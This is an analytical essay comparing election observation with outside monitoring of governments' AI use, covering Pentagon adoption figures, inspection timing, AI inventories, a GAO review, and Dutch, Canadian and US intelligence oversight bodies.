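Officials do not agree on the size of the workforce. Michael spoke of three and a half million people, and Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, calculated that 1.5 million would be 43 per cent of that total. Mazol spoke of 3 million, and the percentage in the CNAS essay implies about 4 million. Depending on which total is used, the 1.7 million users make up between 42 and 57 per cent of the department.

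These figures mostly describe office work, so they are weak evidence about coercive power. Michael's examples were job descriptions and the reports that the Pentagon owes Congress, and he said he was talking about "the average employee", not soldiers in combat commands. But the figures do show how quickly a government can act once it decides to. The Pentagon took 54 days from the launch order to the launch, and had its first million users about two months later. The whole process took about as long as ODIHR needed between its first visit to Budapest and the vote. An annual inspection could have missed all of it. Mazol says the same kind of models will now go to the secret and top-secret networks, where outsiders cannot count on getting user figures.

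### The day after the inspectors leave

Suppose a government lets inspectors spend a week examining a system that helps plan air strikes. They find that an officer approves every target and that the system refuses orders to attack the country's own parliament. On Friday they write a favourable report and go home. On Saturday an engineer replaces the model with one that obeys any order from the president's office. The building and the screens look the same, but the report no longer describes the system in use.

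A government can change an AI system whenever it likes, so inspectors' findings may stop being true after they leave. Election observers judge an event, and their findings stay true once it is over. By the day after a vote, the polling stations have closed and, in a country like Hungary, the election office has published the results from each one, so anyone who later changes the totals has to explain the difference.

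It can also do so without replacing the model. AISI limits the amount of text a model may process on each of its hacking tasks so that results stay comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. With the limit in place, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not fully master one of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it solved that task on every attempt. A government could show inspectors a system with a low computing limit, then raise the limit afterwards and have a more capable system with the same model.

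Most such changes would be innocent. After AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. At US Army Cyber Command, people review the work of AI agents every day, retrain the agents when necessary and gradually let them do more alone. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the commander said in October that a human still checks all of the agents' work. Inspectors could confirm this in October and their finding could be out of date by spring, even if no one had deceived them.

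The same goes for official assurances about targeting. Michael said in June that people still draw up target lists "independent of AI" and that AI only helps choose when to strike and with what weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). An inspector could check that claim on any given day, but the public would have no way to learn when it stopped being true.

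Surprise visits would help a little. Suppose inspectors come at random moments, once a year on average, and a government misuses a system for three months. The chance of at least one visit during those months is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 per cent. With four visits a year, it rises to 63 per cent. Surprise works well in prisons because a prison cannot empty an overcrowded cell in the time it takes inspectors to get through the gate, but an operator might restore the approved version of a program in that time.

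### Events instead of dates

This contrast may be too sharp, because serious election observation lasts longer than a day. The Declaration tells missions to cover the periods before and after the vote, and "not to over-emphasize the importance of election day observations". ODIHR found the ruling party's advantages in Hungary this way. So observers already know how to follow a slow process with a small team, and a monitor of state AI could borrow the practice. But long-term observers still plan around an election date. They know when to arrive and when they can leave, and they are mostly absent between elections.

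State AI programmes have no election day, but they do involve events with specific dates. Governments sign contracts, authorise systems for use on secret networks, pay for large training runs and replace one model with another. It would be better for a monitor to report on each of these events than to wait for an anniversary.

The Pentagon would have provided plenty of occasions during the year. It announced agreements in May with eight technology companies for operational use of their AI, and in August that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month.

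That last change shows how an event-triggered report could be useful. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and after the talks failed it declared the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is fighting in court. When the Pentagon changed suppliers, it may therefore also have changed the limits on what its AI can do. A monitor with access to the new contracts could have reported within weeks whether they contain similar limits.

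Events of this kind are hard to hide from the people involved. A contract leaves invoices, and thousands of users notice when a familiar model disappears. Some US bills would require the government to notify Congress of certain uses of military AI by a deadline. It would be easier to prove that the government missed the deadline than that it abused the AI.

The weakness is that the government usually knows first whether an event has happened, and for secret systems it may be the only one that knows. Voters would notice a cancelled election but not an unannounced authorisation. A government could also split a large change into updates too small to count. Army Cyber Command's approach would cause trouble even without any deception, because its agents gain autonomy task by task and no single day marks the end of human control. The rules would have to name a threshold in advance, such as the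 first time an agent acts on a network without a person's approval.

If the threshold is too low, the monitor will have more changes to handle than it can manage. Michael says that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week", and a report on every update would need a staff as large as the one that runs the systems. If the threshold is too high, the monitor may miss the important change.

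Event-triggered reports can also imply more than the monitor has checked. The Declaration allows specialised missions to examine one part of an election, such as voter registration, if they state publicly that they draw no conclusion about the whole election. A monitor that had approved ten contracts in a row would need to make a similar statement, because a good contract is not evidence of how an army uses what it bought.

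### Continuous watching

Nuclear inspectors have long had to monitor something that is always present. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It sets "timeliness goals" for detecting a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into parts for a bomb. The agency aims to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in fresh form within one month. The goal is three months for spent reactor fuel, from which a state would first have to extract the plutonium, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work.

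The interval thus depends on the danger of the material and not on the calendar. A monitor of AI could adopt the principle by visiting a system that flags welfare claims once a year and one that proposes targets every few weeks. It could also use the growth formula in reverse. To keep growth between visits below a factor *g*, inspectors must return at least every

T = d × log₂(g)

months. With a doubling time of four months, a monitor that will tolerate a doubling has to come every four months, and one that will tolerate growth of only half has to come about every ten weeks.

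But the nuclear goals rest on chemistry and engineering, which change slowly and on which experts from rival states can agree. There is no accepted figure for how long a government needs to turn a lawful AI system into an instrument of repression. If one engineer can make the change in a day, inspectors cannot visit often enough to catch it in time. The IAEA partly addresses this problem by leaving cameras and seals in nuclear plants, so that inspectors can tell on their next visit whether anyone has moved the material. The AI counterpart would be a record of every change to a system, kept so that the system's operators cannot alter the record unnoticed. The nuclear precedent also has a political limit, because the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to the agency.

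Instead of visiting a company often, evaluators could stay there. On 12 September 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. With enough access, evaluators inside a company could see a new version of a model when engineers make it, rather than when the company chooses to send it out for testing. This is the right kind of remedy for the thought experiment, since someone would be in the building on Saturday. But evaluators who stay may come to depend on the company, a risk that is smaller for short visits.

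These pledges by companies about themselves give nobody a right to enter a ministry or a military base. An evaluator at OpenAI might examine a model before the Pentagon receives it, but soldiers then use the model on closed networks, with data and instructions that the evaluator never sees. The Pentagon can also change its supplier, and it had almost finished removing Anthropic's models from its classified systems by the time Anthropic made its pledge. To cover state AI, evaluators would need a place in the command or agency that runs the system and a right to see changes before they take effect, which only the government could grant.

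## Counting polling stations and counting AI systems

A monitor with a right of entry still needs to know where to go. Election observers can use the list of polling stations that the election office must publish for voters. With that list, a few hundred observers can judge a vote by tens of millions of people. The Pentagon has no duty to publish a list of its AI systems, so what a monitor could learn about them would depend heavily on how complete a list it could get.

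### How a small sample can describe a whole election

Polling stations all do the same job under the same rules on the same day, and each handles only a small share of the votes. Statisticians call the complete list of stations a sampling frame. Anyone who draws stations from it at random can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the country as a whole.

Observers use this in a parallel vote tabulation, an independent estimate of the result. They go to randomly chosen stations, watch officials count the ballots, and send each station's figures to a central office that works out the national shares. An exit poll depends on voters' honesty about how they voted, but a parallel tabulation uses the actual count. The margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is about

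1.96 × s / √n

where *s* is the standard deviation of a candidate's share from one station to another and *n* is the number of stations. With 1,000 stations and a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is 1.96 × 15 / 31.6, or about 0.9 points. If the sample gives a candidate 54 per cent, the true share is very probably between 53.1 and 54.9. (This treats all stations as equal in size, whereas a real tabulation gives more weight to the larger ones.) The size of the country hardly matters, so the same 1,000 stations would do for a country with 10,000 stations or 100,000.

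In Kenya's presidential election of August 2022, the chairman of the electoral commission declared William Ruto the winner with 50.5 per cent, against 48.9 per cent for Raila Odinga, but four of the seven commissioners disowned the result. The Elections Observation Group, a coalition of Kenyan civic and religious organisations, had sent observers to a random sample of 1,000 polling stations. It estimated 50.7 per cent for Ruto and 48.7 per cent for Odinga, each with a margin of error of 2.1 points. This made it hard to argue that someone had moved several points between the polling stations and the national total. It could not rule out a smaller change, which mattered because Ruto needed more than half the votes to avoid a second round. The Supreme Court later upheld his victory.

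Kenya's margin of 2.1 points was more than twice the one in the worked example, although the number of stations was the same. By the formula, that margin corresponds to a standard deviation of about 34 points. This is plausible in a country where many communities vote almost as a bloc, so results can differ widely from one station to the next. A sample of a given size gives a less precise estimate when the units vary more.

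Observers also look for misconduct, which calls for a different calculation. If a share *p* of stations is corrupted, the chance that *n* random visits find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of polling stations are corrupted and observers visit 400 at random, the chance that they visit at least one corrupted station is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98 per cent. The chance that they detect corruption falls to 87 per cent if they recognise it only half the time. If only one station in 1,000 is corrupted, the chance of visiting one is 33 per cent, but corruption that rare seldom changes a national result.

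Both calculations require a random sample. If officials can predict which stations observers will visit, they can cheat in the others. ODIHR rated 99 per cent of the stations it visited in Hungary positively, but that figure applies to the whole country only to the extent that ODIHR's selection of stations was close to random.

### What an incomplete list does

A sample can only find what is on the list. The chance of detecting a violation is therefore

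P(detection) = P(listed) × P(detection if listed)

Suppose a government breaks its own law with one AI system, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the system belongs to a programme missing from the list. Even if inspectors examine every listed system and never make a mistake, they have at most a 10 per cent chance of finding the violation, and adding more inspectors would not raise that limit.

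A clean report would then be only weak evidence that there was no violation. If the public thought beforehand that there was a 50 per cent chance of a violation somewhere, a perfect inspection of everything on the list that found nothing should lower this only to about 47 per cent. If the list were complete, the same result should lower it to zero.

The 90 per cent is only an illustration, but there are reasons to expect a high figure. The government compiles the list, and an official who plans to abuse a system will want to keep it off. An honest government may also leave off its most powerful systems to hide them from foreign rivals, and those systems matter most in the coup scenarios.

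Election officials have much less scope to hide a polling station than a state has to hide an AI system, which can work without reporting a figure to anyone. A station's votes have to enter the total, and parties can compare the total with the list of stations. Cheats have tended instead to list stations that never opened. After Afghanistan's 2009 presidential election, Western and Afghan officials told reporters that hundreds of stations that existed only on paper had returned votes. Randomly choosing which stations to observe can catch this kind of fraud, because it eventually sends an observer to a place where nobody is voting.

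Even with a complete list, monitors would face the problem that AI systems are not alike. A corrupt polling station can add only a limited number of false votes, so observers can miss a few stations and still judge the election. Among several hundred military AI systems, one might matter more than all the others together. A monitor that drew 10 systems at random from the 378 the Pentagon reported in February 2026 would have a 2.6 per cent chance of including any particular one. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need to inspect 360.

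A monitor would do better to inspect all the dangerous systems and a random sample of the rest. It could then generalise from the sample to the other ordinary systems. But it would first have to know enough about every system to tell which are dangerous.

### The American lists

The US government publishes a list of its AI uses, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget compiles from agencies' own inventories. For 2025, about 40 agencies reported some 3,600 uses, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The list includes pilots and uses still in preparation, and about 9 per cent of the entries are for uses that have ended. Agencies are supposed to mark "high-impact" uses, such as those that largely decide a matter affecting someone's civil rights or safety, but the number they disclose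 varies widely.

The federal inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research. It covers federal policing, where the Justice Department alone reported more than 300 uses of AI, but not the state and local forces that do most of the policing in the United States. A reader can therefore learn something from it about policing, a little about surveillance, and almost nothing about the other two fields of state AI power, the military and intelligence.

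Even for the agencies it covers, the total depends on what they count as a use. NASA reported 18 uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's strategy and actual use of AI had not changed much, but that the agency had begun to include research projects it had previously left out. This change in reporting accounts for more than a quarter of the growth in the government's total. Similar changes may explain some of the earlier growth. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

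The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked the inventories as well as counting their entries. In December 2023, GAO reported that 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate information. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors selected nine AI purchases by civilian agencies. They learned of one from agency leaders because it was not in the public inventory. That purchase was recent, so the inventory may have been out of date. Any annual list of a fast-changing activity will have such gaps, even if nobody is hiding anything.

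Unlike most federal agencies, the Pentagon does not have to keep or publish an AI inventory. Officials let GAO auditors read a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, from which the auditors picked four. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states that in February 2026 officials reported 378 AI uses and said the true number was probably higher. An earlier GAO review counted at least 685 AI projects at the Pentagon as of April 2021. Because "activities", "uses" and "projects" are different units, these figures cannot be used to tell whether the Pentagon's AI work has grown or shrunk. GAO (2022) found that the Pentagon lacked a high-level plan for a complete inventory.

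Better records would help, but officials would still have to decide what counts as one AI system. GenAI.mil could be one entry or thousands, depending on whether officials count the platform or each task an office gives it. Election officials don't have this problem because a polling station is one place with one set of ballots.

### The GAO review of October 2026

The fullest recent outside review of the Pentagon's AI is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. A Senate committee had asked how well the department was carrying out and overseeing its "Responsible AI" policy. The report describes this policy as the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which is also meant to speed up their adoption.

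The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists those parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The ten projects, out of more than 300, included tools to recognise targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

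GAO's ten cases covered a range of organisations and were not a random sample. The Army, with about a million soldiers including reserves, contributed one project, as did the far smaller Defense Threat Reduction Agency. GAO cautioned that the cases cannot show how common its findings are across the department.

The main answers, as EconoTimes and KJZZ report them, were these:

| What officials said about their project | Projects out of 10 |
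|---|---|
| They had taken at least one step towards proper governance | 10 |
| They had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| They had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | 7 |
| They did not know whether anyone would | 3 |
| They had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| None of the project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for Responsible AI | 4 |

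Some of these answers are hard to judge as good or bad. The six teams that had identified risks may have had more dangerous systems than the other four, or they may have looked harder. Some projects were at an early stage, so their managers may not yet have had to decide about monitoring. The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished that memo from a formal department instruction.

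Other answers describe obstacles that an outside monitor would also face. An Air Force respondent complained of having too little insight into the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. Bot Mutiny also reports that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the department's 2022 plan.

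The findings about the responsible office are more damaging. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for Responsible AI, including one for an ethicist, but it had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was being restructured. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still unfinished in April 2026. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months.

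GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and address the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to define who is responsible for what in its AI work. The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations in an email. By 22 October it had carried out neither, and it did not answer NPR's question about when it would, according to KJZZ. Its agreement on staffing is hard to reconcile with what its officials had told the auditors about the vacant posts.

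GAO's survey shows that at least three Pentagon projects had managers who did not know whether anyone would monitor the outputs, but it cannot establish how many such projects there are in total. Even if GAO had drawn its ten projects at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent, or roughly 25 to 247 of the 378 uses. The finding about posts has no such margin of error, because GAO counted all ten posts.

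The survey also recorded what officials said, whereas election observers watch the count themselves. An official has little reason to invent a gap in oversight, so "don't know" is fairly believable, but "yes, we will monitor it" is a promise that nobody had yet tested. Officials gave their answers between June and August 2025, before GenAI.mil existed. GAO published them 14 months after the survey closed, although it updated its summaries of the projects to March 2026.

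Still, GAO got further than any outsider could have, because it is a domestic body with legal rights of access and needed no invitation from the Pentagon. Those rights are weaker in the intelligence agencies. GAO also identified specific vacancies in a named office, so Congress can check next year whether they have been filled.

### Signs visible from outside

A monitor without any access can still look for traces that AI systems leave in public. How useful these traces are depends on what the monitor wants to know.

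| Sign | Capability | Use | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | Supplier, price and sometimes the product | The buyer and the stated purpose | Little, unless the contract terms are public |
| Chips | A rough limit on what a government can train or run itself | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Electricity | The size of a large data centre | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Job notices | Skills an agency wants | Sometimes the task and the place | Whether it is seeking testers or auditors |
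| Records requests | Manuals and test results, if released | Dates, users and numbers of searches, if released | Written rules and evidence of audits |

Procurement records are usually the best place to start, because even a secretive agency has to pay its suppliers. *American Dragnet* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's law school, drew on hundreds of records requests and more than 100,000 spending transactions by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It estimated that the agency spent about $2.8 billion on surveillance, data collection and data sharing between 2008 and 2021, a scale that no single contract would have shown.

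But the public contract database omits classified contracts, and the Pentagon's entries appear after a 90-day delay. GAO's review of acquisitions found that some advanced AI reaches agencies through agreements outside the normal procurement regulations. Suppliers also sometimes offered AI that an agency had not asked for, so a search for official requests would have missed it. And a contract for a general-purpose model may look the same whether an office uses the model to draft job descriptions or to choose targets.

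Chips and electricity are better indicators of capability. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw tens or hundreds of megawatts. These data centres need permits, power lines and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph them. A government would therefore find it hard to train its own leading model in complete secrecy.

Running an AI model takes much less power than training it. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. A police force could run a capable surveillance system on a few of these servers, or rent space in a commercial data centre that serves thousands of other customers. Outsiders may also know little about a data centre beyond its size. When the US National Security Agency built one in Utah in the early 2010s, reporters knew that it would need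 about 65 megawatts, but that figure did not reveal whose messages the agency was searching. The public learned much more about that from the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

Job notices are weaker evidence. An advertisement for engineers with top-secret clearance and experience of target recognition suggests what an agency plans to do, but not whether it succeeded. Outsiders would also struggle to judge how complete their collection of notices was, since GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its own AI workforce. An advertised oversight post protects no one while it is vacant, and seven of the Pentagon's ten oversight posts were vacant.

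Of these sources, records requests reveal the most about control, because they can show whether an agency checks how its officers use a system, which a photograph of a data centre or a list of payments cannot. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), by another group at Georgetown, drew on more than 100 requests to American police forces and other agencies about face recognition. Of the 52 agencies found to have used the technology, only nine said they logged and audited officers' searches for misuse, and only one, the Michigan State Police, supplied documents showing that its audits worked.

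Records requests work much less well against armies and intelligence services. US law lets agencies withhold classified records and sometimes refuse to say whether a record exists. A requester can sue, but the case takes months or years, and judges usually defer to the government on national security. A refusal does not prove abuse, and neither does a government's decision to turn monitors away.

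These sources could also help estimate how complete an official list is. Suppose outside researchers use contracts, news reports and released records to identify 100 military AI systems, and a monitor with access to the Pentagon's classified list finds 60 of them on it. If the 100 are typical, the list is about 60 per cent complete, and since it has 378 entries, the total is about 630. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. But the 100 would probably not be typical. The best-hidden systems would be missing from both lists, so the estimate would be too low. The 40 systems missing from the official list would still be real, and the monitor could ask why each had been left off.

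A legislature could also make it harder to leave AI systems off the list by borrowing a rule from elections, where votes from an unlisted polling station do not count. A law could similarly forbid payment for any AI system that is not on a list monitors can read. Auditors already check payments, and an official who bought an unlisted system would risk breaking public spending law as well. The rule would work best for custom-built systems, such as target-recognition software, and badly for general-purpose models, because an office can give a model it already has a new task without paying for anything. For example, GenAI.mil would be on the list, but the list might never show that an office had begun using it to rank protesters by threat.

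## Free publication and classified information

A monitor that visited every military AI system on a complete list would still have to report its findings. ODIHR published its assessment of Hungary's election the day after the vote, without needing the government's approval. But much of what a monitor would see in an intelligence agency or a military headquarters is classified, and publishing it would usually be a crime.

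### The rule against nondisclosure agreements

Paragraph 12 of the Declaration of Principles makes freedom to publish one of the conditions for sending a mission. In the ACE Project's text, the host must also give observers access to all election technologies, including the process for certifying voting machines, without asking them to sign "confidentiality or other nondisclosure agreements". No "governmental, security or electoral authority" may interfere in the choice of individual observers or try to limit their numbers.

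The ban on nondisclosure agreements leaves observers free to explain what they find. A company that sells voting machines may treat its software as a trade secret. An observer who had promised to protect that secret could find a fault in the count and be unable to tell voters what it was.

A monitor of classified AI could not meet these conditions. Its staff would need security clearances, so the host would decide who could take part. In the United States, they would have to sign the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, and officials would check their reports for secrets before publication. An organisation that followed the Declaration would therefore decline to send a mission. It also could not accept the terms and then break them, because paragraph 9 requires missions to respect the host country's laws.

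Election observation missions have access, freedom to publish, and members chosen without the host's approval. One hypothesis is that a monitor of classified AI can have only some of these at once, because a government would show its secrets only to people it trusts to keep them. If it could not choose the members, it would want to control what they publish, and if it could control neither, it would not let them in.

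### Cleared monitors in the Netherlands

A cleared monitor has staff with security clearances, who may see classified material but not publish it freely. The Netherlands has two, which oversee the civilian (AIVD) and military (MIVD) intelligence services under the Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017.

When a minister approves a phone tap, a hack or another intrusive method, the TIB, a small commission made up mostly of former judges, decides whether the approval is lawful before the operation begins. If the TIB refuses, the operation cannot go ahead. The TIB reviewed 4,615 requests in 2025. DutchNews (2025) reports 4,455 requests for the year before and an approval rate of about 96 per cent. That rate could mean that the commission is lenient, or that the services ask only for what they expect to get. The commission's annual report is more informative because it describes the kinds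 of request the TIB rejected. Some targeted people and companies that nobody suspected of being a threat, and others would have collected data about large numbers of people.

The CTIVD mainly investigates after the fact whether the services obeyed the law. Its powers are clearest in *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), its report on bulk datasets. These are large collections of personal data, mostly about people the services are not investigating. The investigators searched the services' own computer systems, read internal policies and requests for permission, questioned the services, and examined a sample of datasets chosen by risk. They found employees with unauthorized access to restricted data, and departments that used bulk datasets for supporting work without applying the rules at all. The CTIVD judged both practices unlawful.

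All of this is in a public report that has no secret version. The CTIVD described some working methods only in general terms, but it included every unlawful act it had found. Other reports do have secret parts. The Dutch government sent the classified version of a report on the AIVD to a parliamentary committee, the CIVD. The CIVD's *Annual report 2024* (2025) describes the committee as responsible for scrutinising the classified side of intelligence policy.

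Most of the CTIVD's conclusions are advisory. In the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), ministers accepted most of the recommendations on bulk data wholly or in part. They refused to create a framework for deciding when the services should assess several datasets together instead of one at a time, arguing that even fairly harmless datasets would then very probably fall under stricter rules. The refusal matters because AI makes it easier to combine datasets. A list of phone numbers reveals little about anyone, but together with flight records and stolen customer files it can reveal a good deal.

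The CTIVD can bind the government in two situations. Its complaints department can issue binding decisions, and in 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the destruction of five bulk datasets. The Dutch government said it would comply immediately. Since July 2024 the CTIVD has also been able to overrule a minister who extends the use of bulk data obtained by methods such as hacking, though the minister can appeal. It has never formally used this power, but in one case a service withdrew its request after the CTIVD said it saw reason to use it, an effect that a count of formal rulings would have missed.

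### What the Dutch monitor found about AI

On 21 September 2026 the committee published an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis in the two services. CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026) summarises the finding that the services are developing and using AI faster than they are introducing the rules, safeguards and staff knowledge to go with it. Blik op Nieuws' *CTIVD* adds that there is no central overview of how the services develop and manage their AI systems. The CTIVD had warned in 2020 that the services were struggling to turn law and policy into practice. So even a monitor with access to the services' computers could not simply ask for a complete list of AI systems.

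The CTIVD's earlier investigation of bulk data also looked at algorithms and found no sign of improper ones in the few datasets it studied closely. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the committee relied partly on the services' logs, and in the same investigation it judged the logging of who had access to which data to be inadequate. The Dutch government has promised better logging but says the level of detail will depend on what is technically feasible.

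Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026) goes further and states that the services "appear to be" training their own AI on citizens' data. When describing the supporting work, the ministers mention test data and technical and cryptological research, but not AI training. Training could fall under those headings, so the group may be right, but readers outside the services cannot check. This problem is common with cleared monitors, because the public can read their conclusions but not the files behind them.

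A proposed law would make the CTIVD's work harder. At present the services must decide how intrusive a bulk dataset is, and which employees may see it, before they use it. According to DutchNews' *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (2026), the bill would let them run AI over a dataset before anyone has decided whether staff may look at it. The safeguard would then begin when a person opens a file, and by then the software might already have selected whose file to open. On 20 October the CTIVD and the TIB jointly said the bill was unbalanced because it expands the services' powers and erodes safeguards.

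### Canada's review of AI

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), established in July 2019, has a broader mandate than the Dutch committees. It can review any national security or intelligence activity of the federal government to assess whether it is lawful, reasonable and necessary. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications, also answers to a committee of parliamentarians and to an Intelligence Commissioner with a quasi-judicial role, according to CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

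NSIRA opened a review of AI on 27 October 2025. *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) reproduces the letter NSIRA sent to the prime minister and 12 other ministers. By law the agency may see everything the departments hold, including classified and legally privileged information, except Cabinet confidences (records of ministers' collective deliberations). In the letter, NSIRA tells departments to expect requests for documents, interviews and system access, and possibly independent inspections of some technical systems.

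The review covers how departments define, use and govern AI, and is meant as a baseline for later reviews. Some of the uses are modest. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) reported in January that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service planned a pilot to assess AI for transcribing audio and translating documents.

When a review is complete, NSIRA sends the classified version to the ministers responsible. Its public annual report includes a summary with the findings, the recommendations and the departments' replies. The recommendations are not binding. Before publishing, NSIRA must consult the departments to make sure nothing in the text would harm national security. Officials can then argue for vaguer wording, but they have no right to change NSIRA's conclusions.

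### The limits on American overseers

GAO's legal rights let it survey ten Pentagon AI projects, but its access to intelligence work is much narrower. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, agencies are to cooperate with GAO but generally not to provide information for reviews of core intelligence activities, which include collection operations and "intelligence analyses and analytical techniques". Software that picks suspicious messages out of millions could easily count as an analytical technique.

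GAO did survey two intelligence agencies, but it asked how they governed a project, not whom a system had identified. Forethought proposes giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security. Extra auditors would help at the Pentagon, but in the intelligence agencies they would face the same directive.

The intelligence committees of Congress see more. By law the president must keep them "fully and currently informed", but in extraordinary circumstances he may limit notice of a covert action to eight senior members of Congress. Briefings on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance after 2001 were similarly restricted. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, who had attended one, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff. A senator in the same position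 would find it even harder to evaluate an AI system, because doing so takes engineers and a long series of tests.

Access to classified information does not give an overseer the right to publish it either. In December 2012 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The public received a summary of about 500 pages two years later, after months of argument over what to black out.

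Secrecy may also extend to AI safeguards. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

Still, members of Congress come closest to having all three of the election observers' freedoms. They need no security clearance, because voters chose them, and the Constitution protects what they say in their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for it. But Gravel got the papers from a leak, not through official access. A senator who revealed secrets from a briefing could lose a place on the committee, and agencies might tell the committee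 less in future.

### Intelligence that belongs to another country

Under the third-party rule, intelligence services share information on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on without the sender's consent. Services take the rule seriously because a partner whose secrets leak may stop sharing them.

The rule can keep information even from a country's own parliament. Germany's foreign intelligence service had searched communications using terms supplied by the American National Security Agency. A parliamentary inquiry asked for the list, and the German government refused because the United States had not agreed to its release. The government instead appointed a former judge, who read the list and reported on it. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal, ruling that the government's interest in keeping its partners' trust outweighed the inquiry's interest in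 seeing the terms.

That list showed what a surveillance system was looking for, which is what a monitor of AI would most want to know. The problem could be worse for AI, because a model may contain information from several countries. If a service trains a model on reports from four allies, it may have to ask all four before it lets an outsider test the model.

Canadian law avoids part of the problem. Cabinet confidences are the only exception to NSIRA's access, so the agency can read foreign intelligence that a department holds, but cannot publish it. The CTIVD works with oversight bodies in other countries, but each body can usually see only its own side of an exchange, and secrecy laws limit what they can tell one another. An international monitor would be in a weaker position, because governments could say that almost any file contained something from an ally.

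### Testing the claim

| Body | Sees classified material | Publishes freely | Members free of government approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIHR at an election | Rarely needs to | Yes | Yes, as far as the host is concerned |
| TIB | Yes, for requests it reviews | Totals and general reasons | Partly, because parliament nominates but the government appoints |
| CTIVD | Yes | Conclusions, but not secret details | Partly, for the same reason |
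| NSIRA | Yes, except Cabinet confidences | Summaries, after consulting departments | No, because the prime minister recommends members |
| GAO | Often at the Pentagon, much less in intelligence | After a security review | Partly, because auditors need clearances |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Much of it, sometimes only a few members | Seldom without the executive's agreement | Yes for members, no for cleared staff |
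| Georgetown's researchers on police and immigration surveillance | No | Yes | Yes |

Only election observers are fully free to publish and to choose their members while also having the access they need, so the claim broadly holds. But the three freedoms do not conflict equally. Access conflicts directly with free publication, because people who may both see a secret and publish it can reveal it whenever they choose. The choice of members is easier to settle, because a government can accept members nominated by parliament if they are bound by secrecy law.

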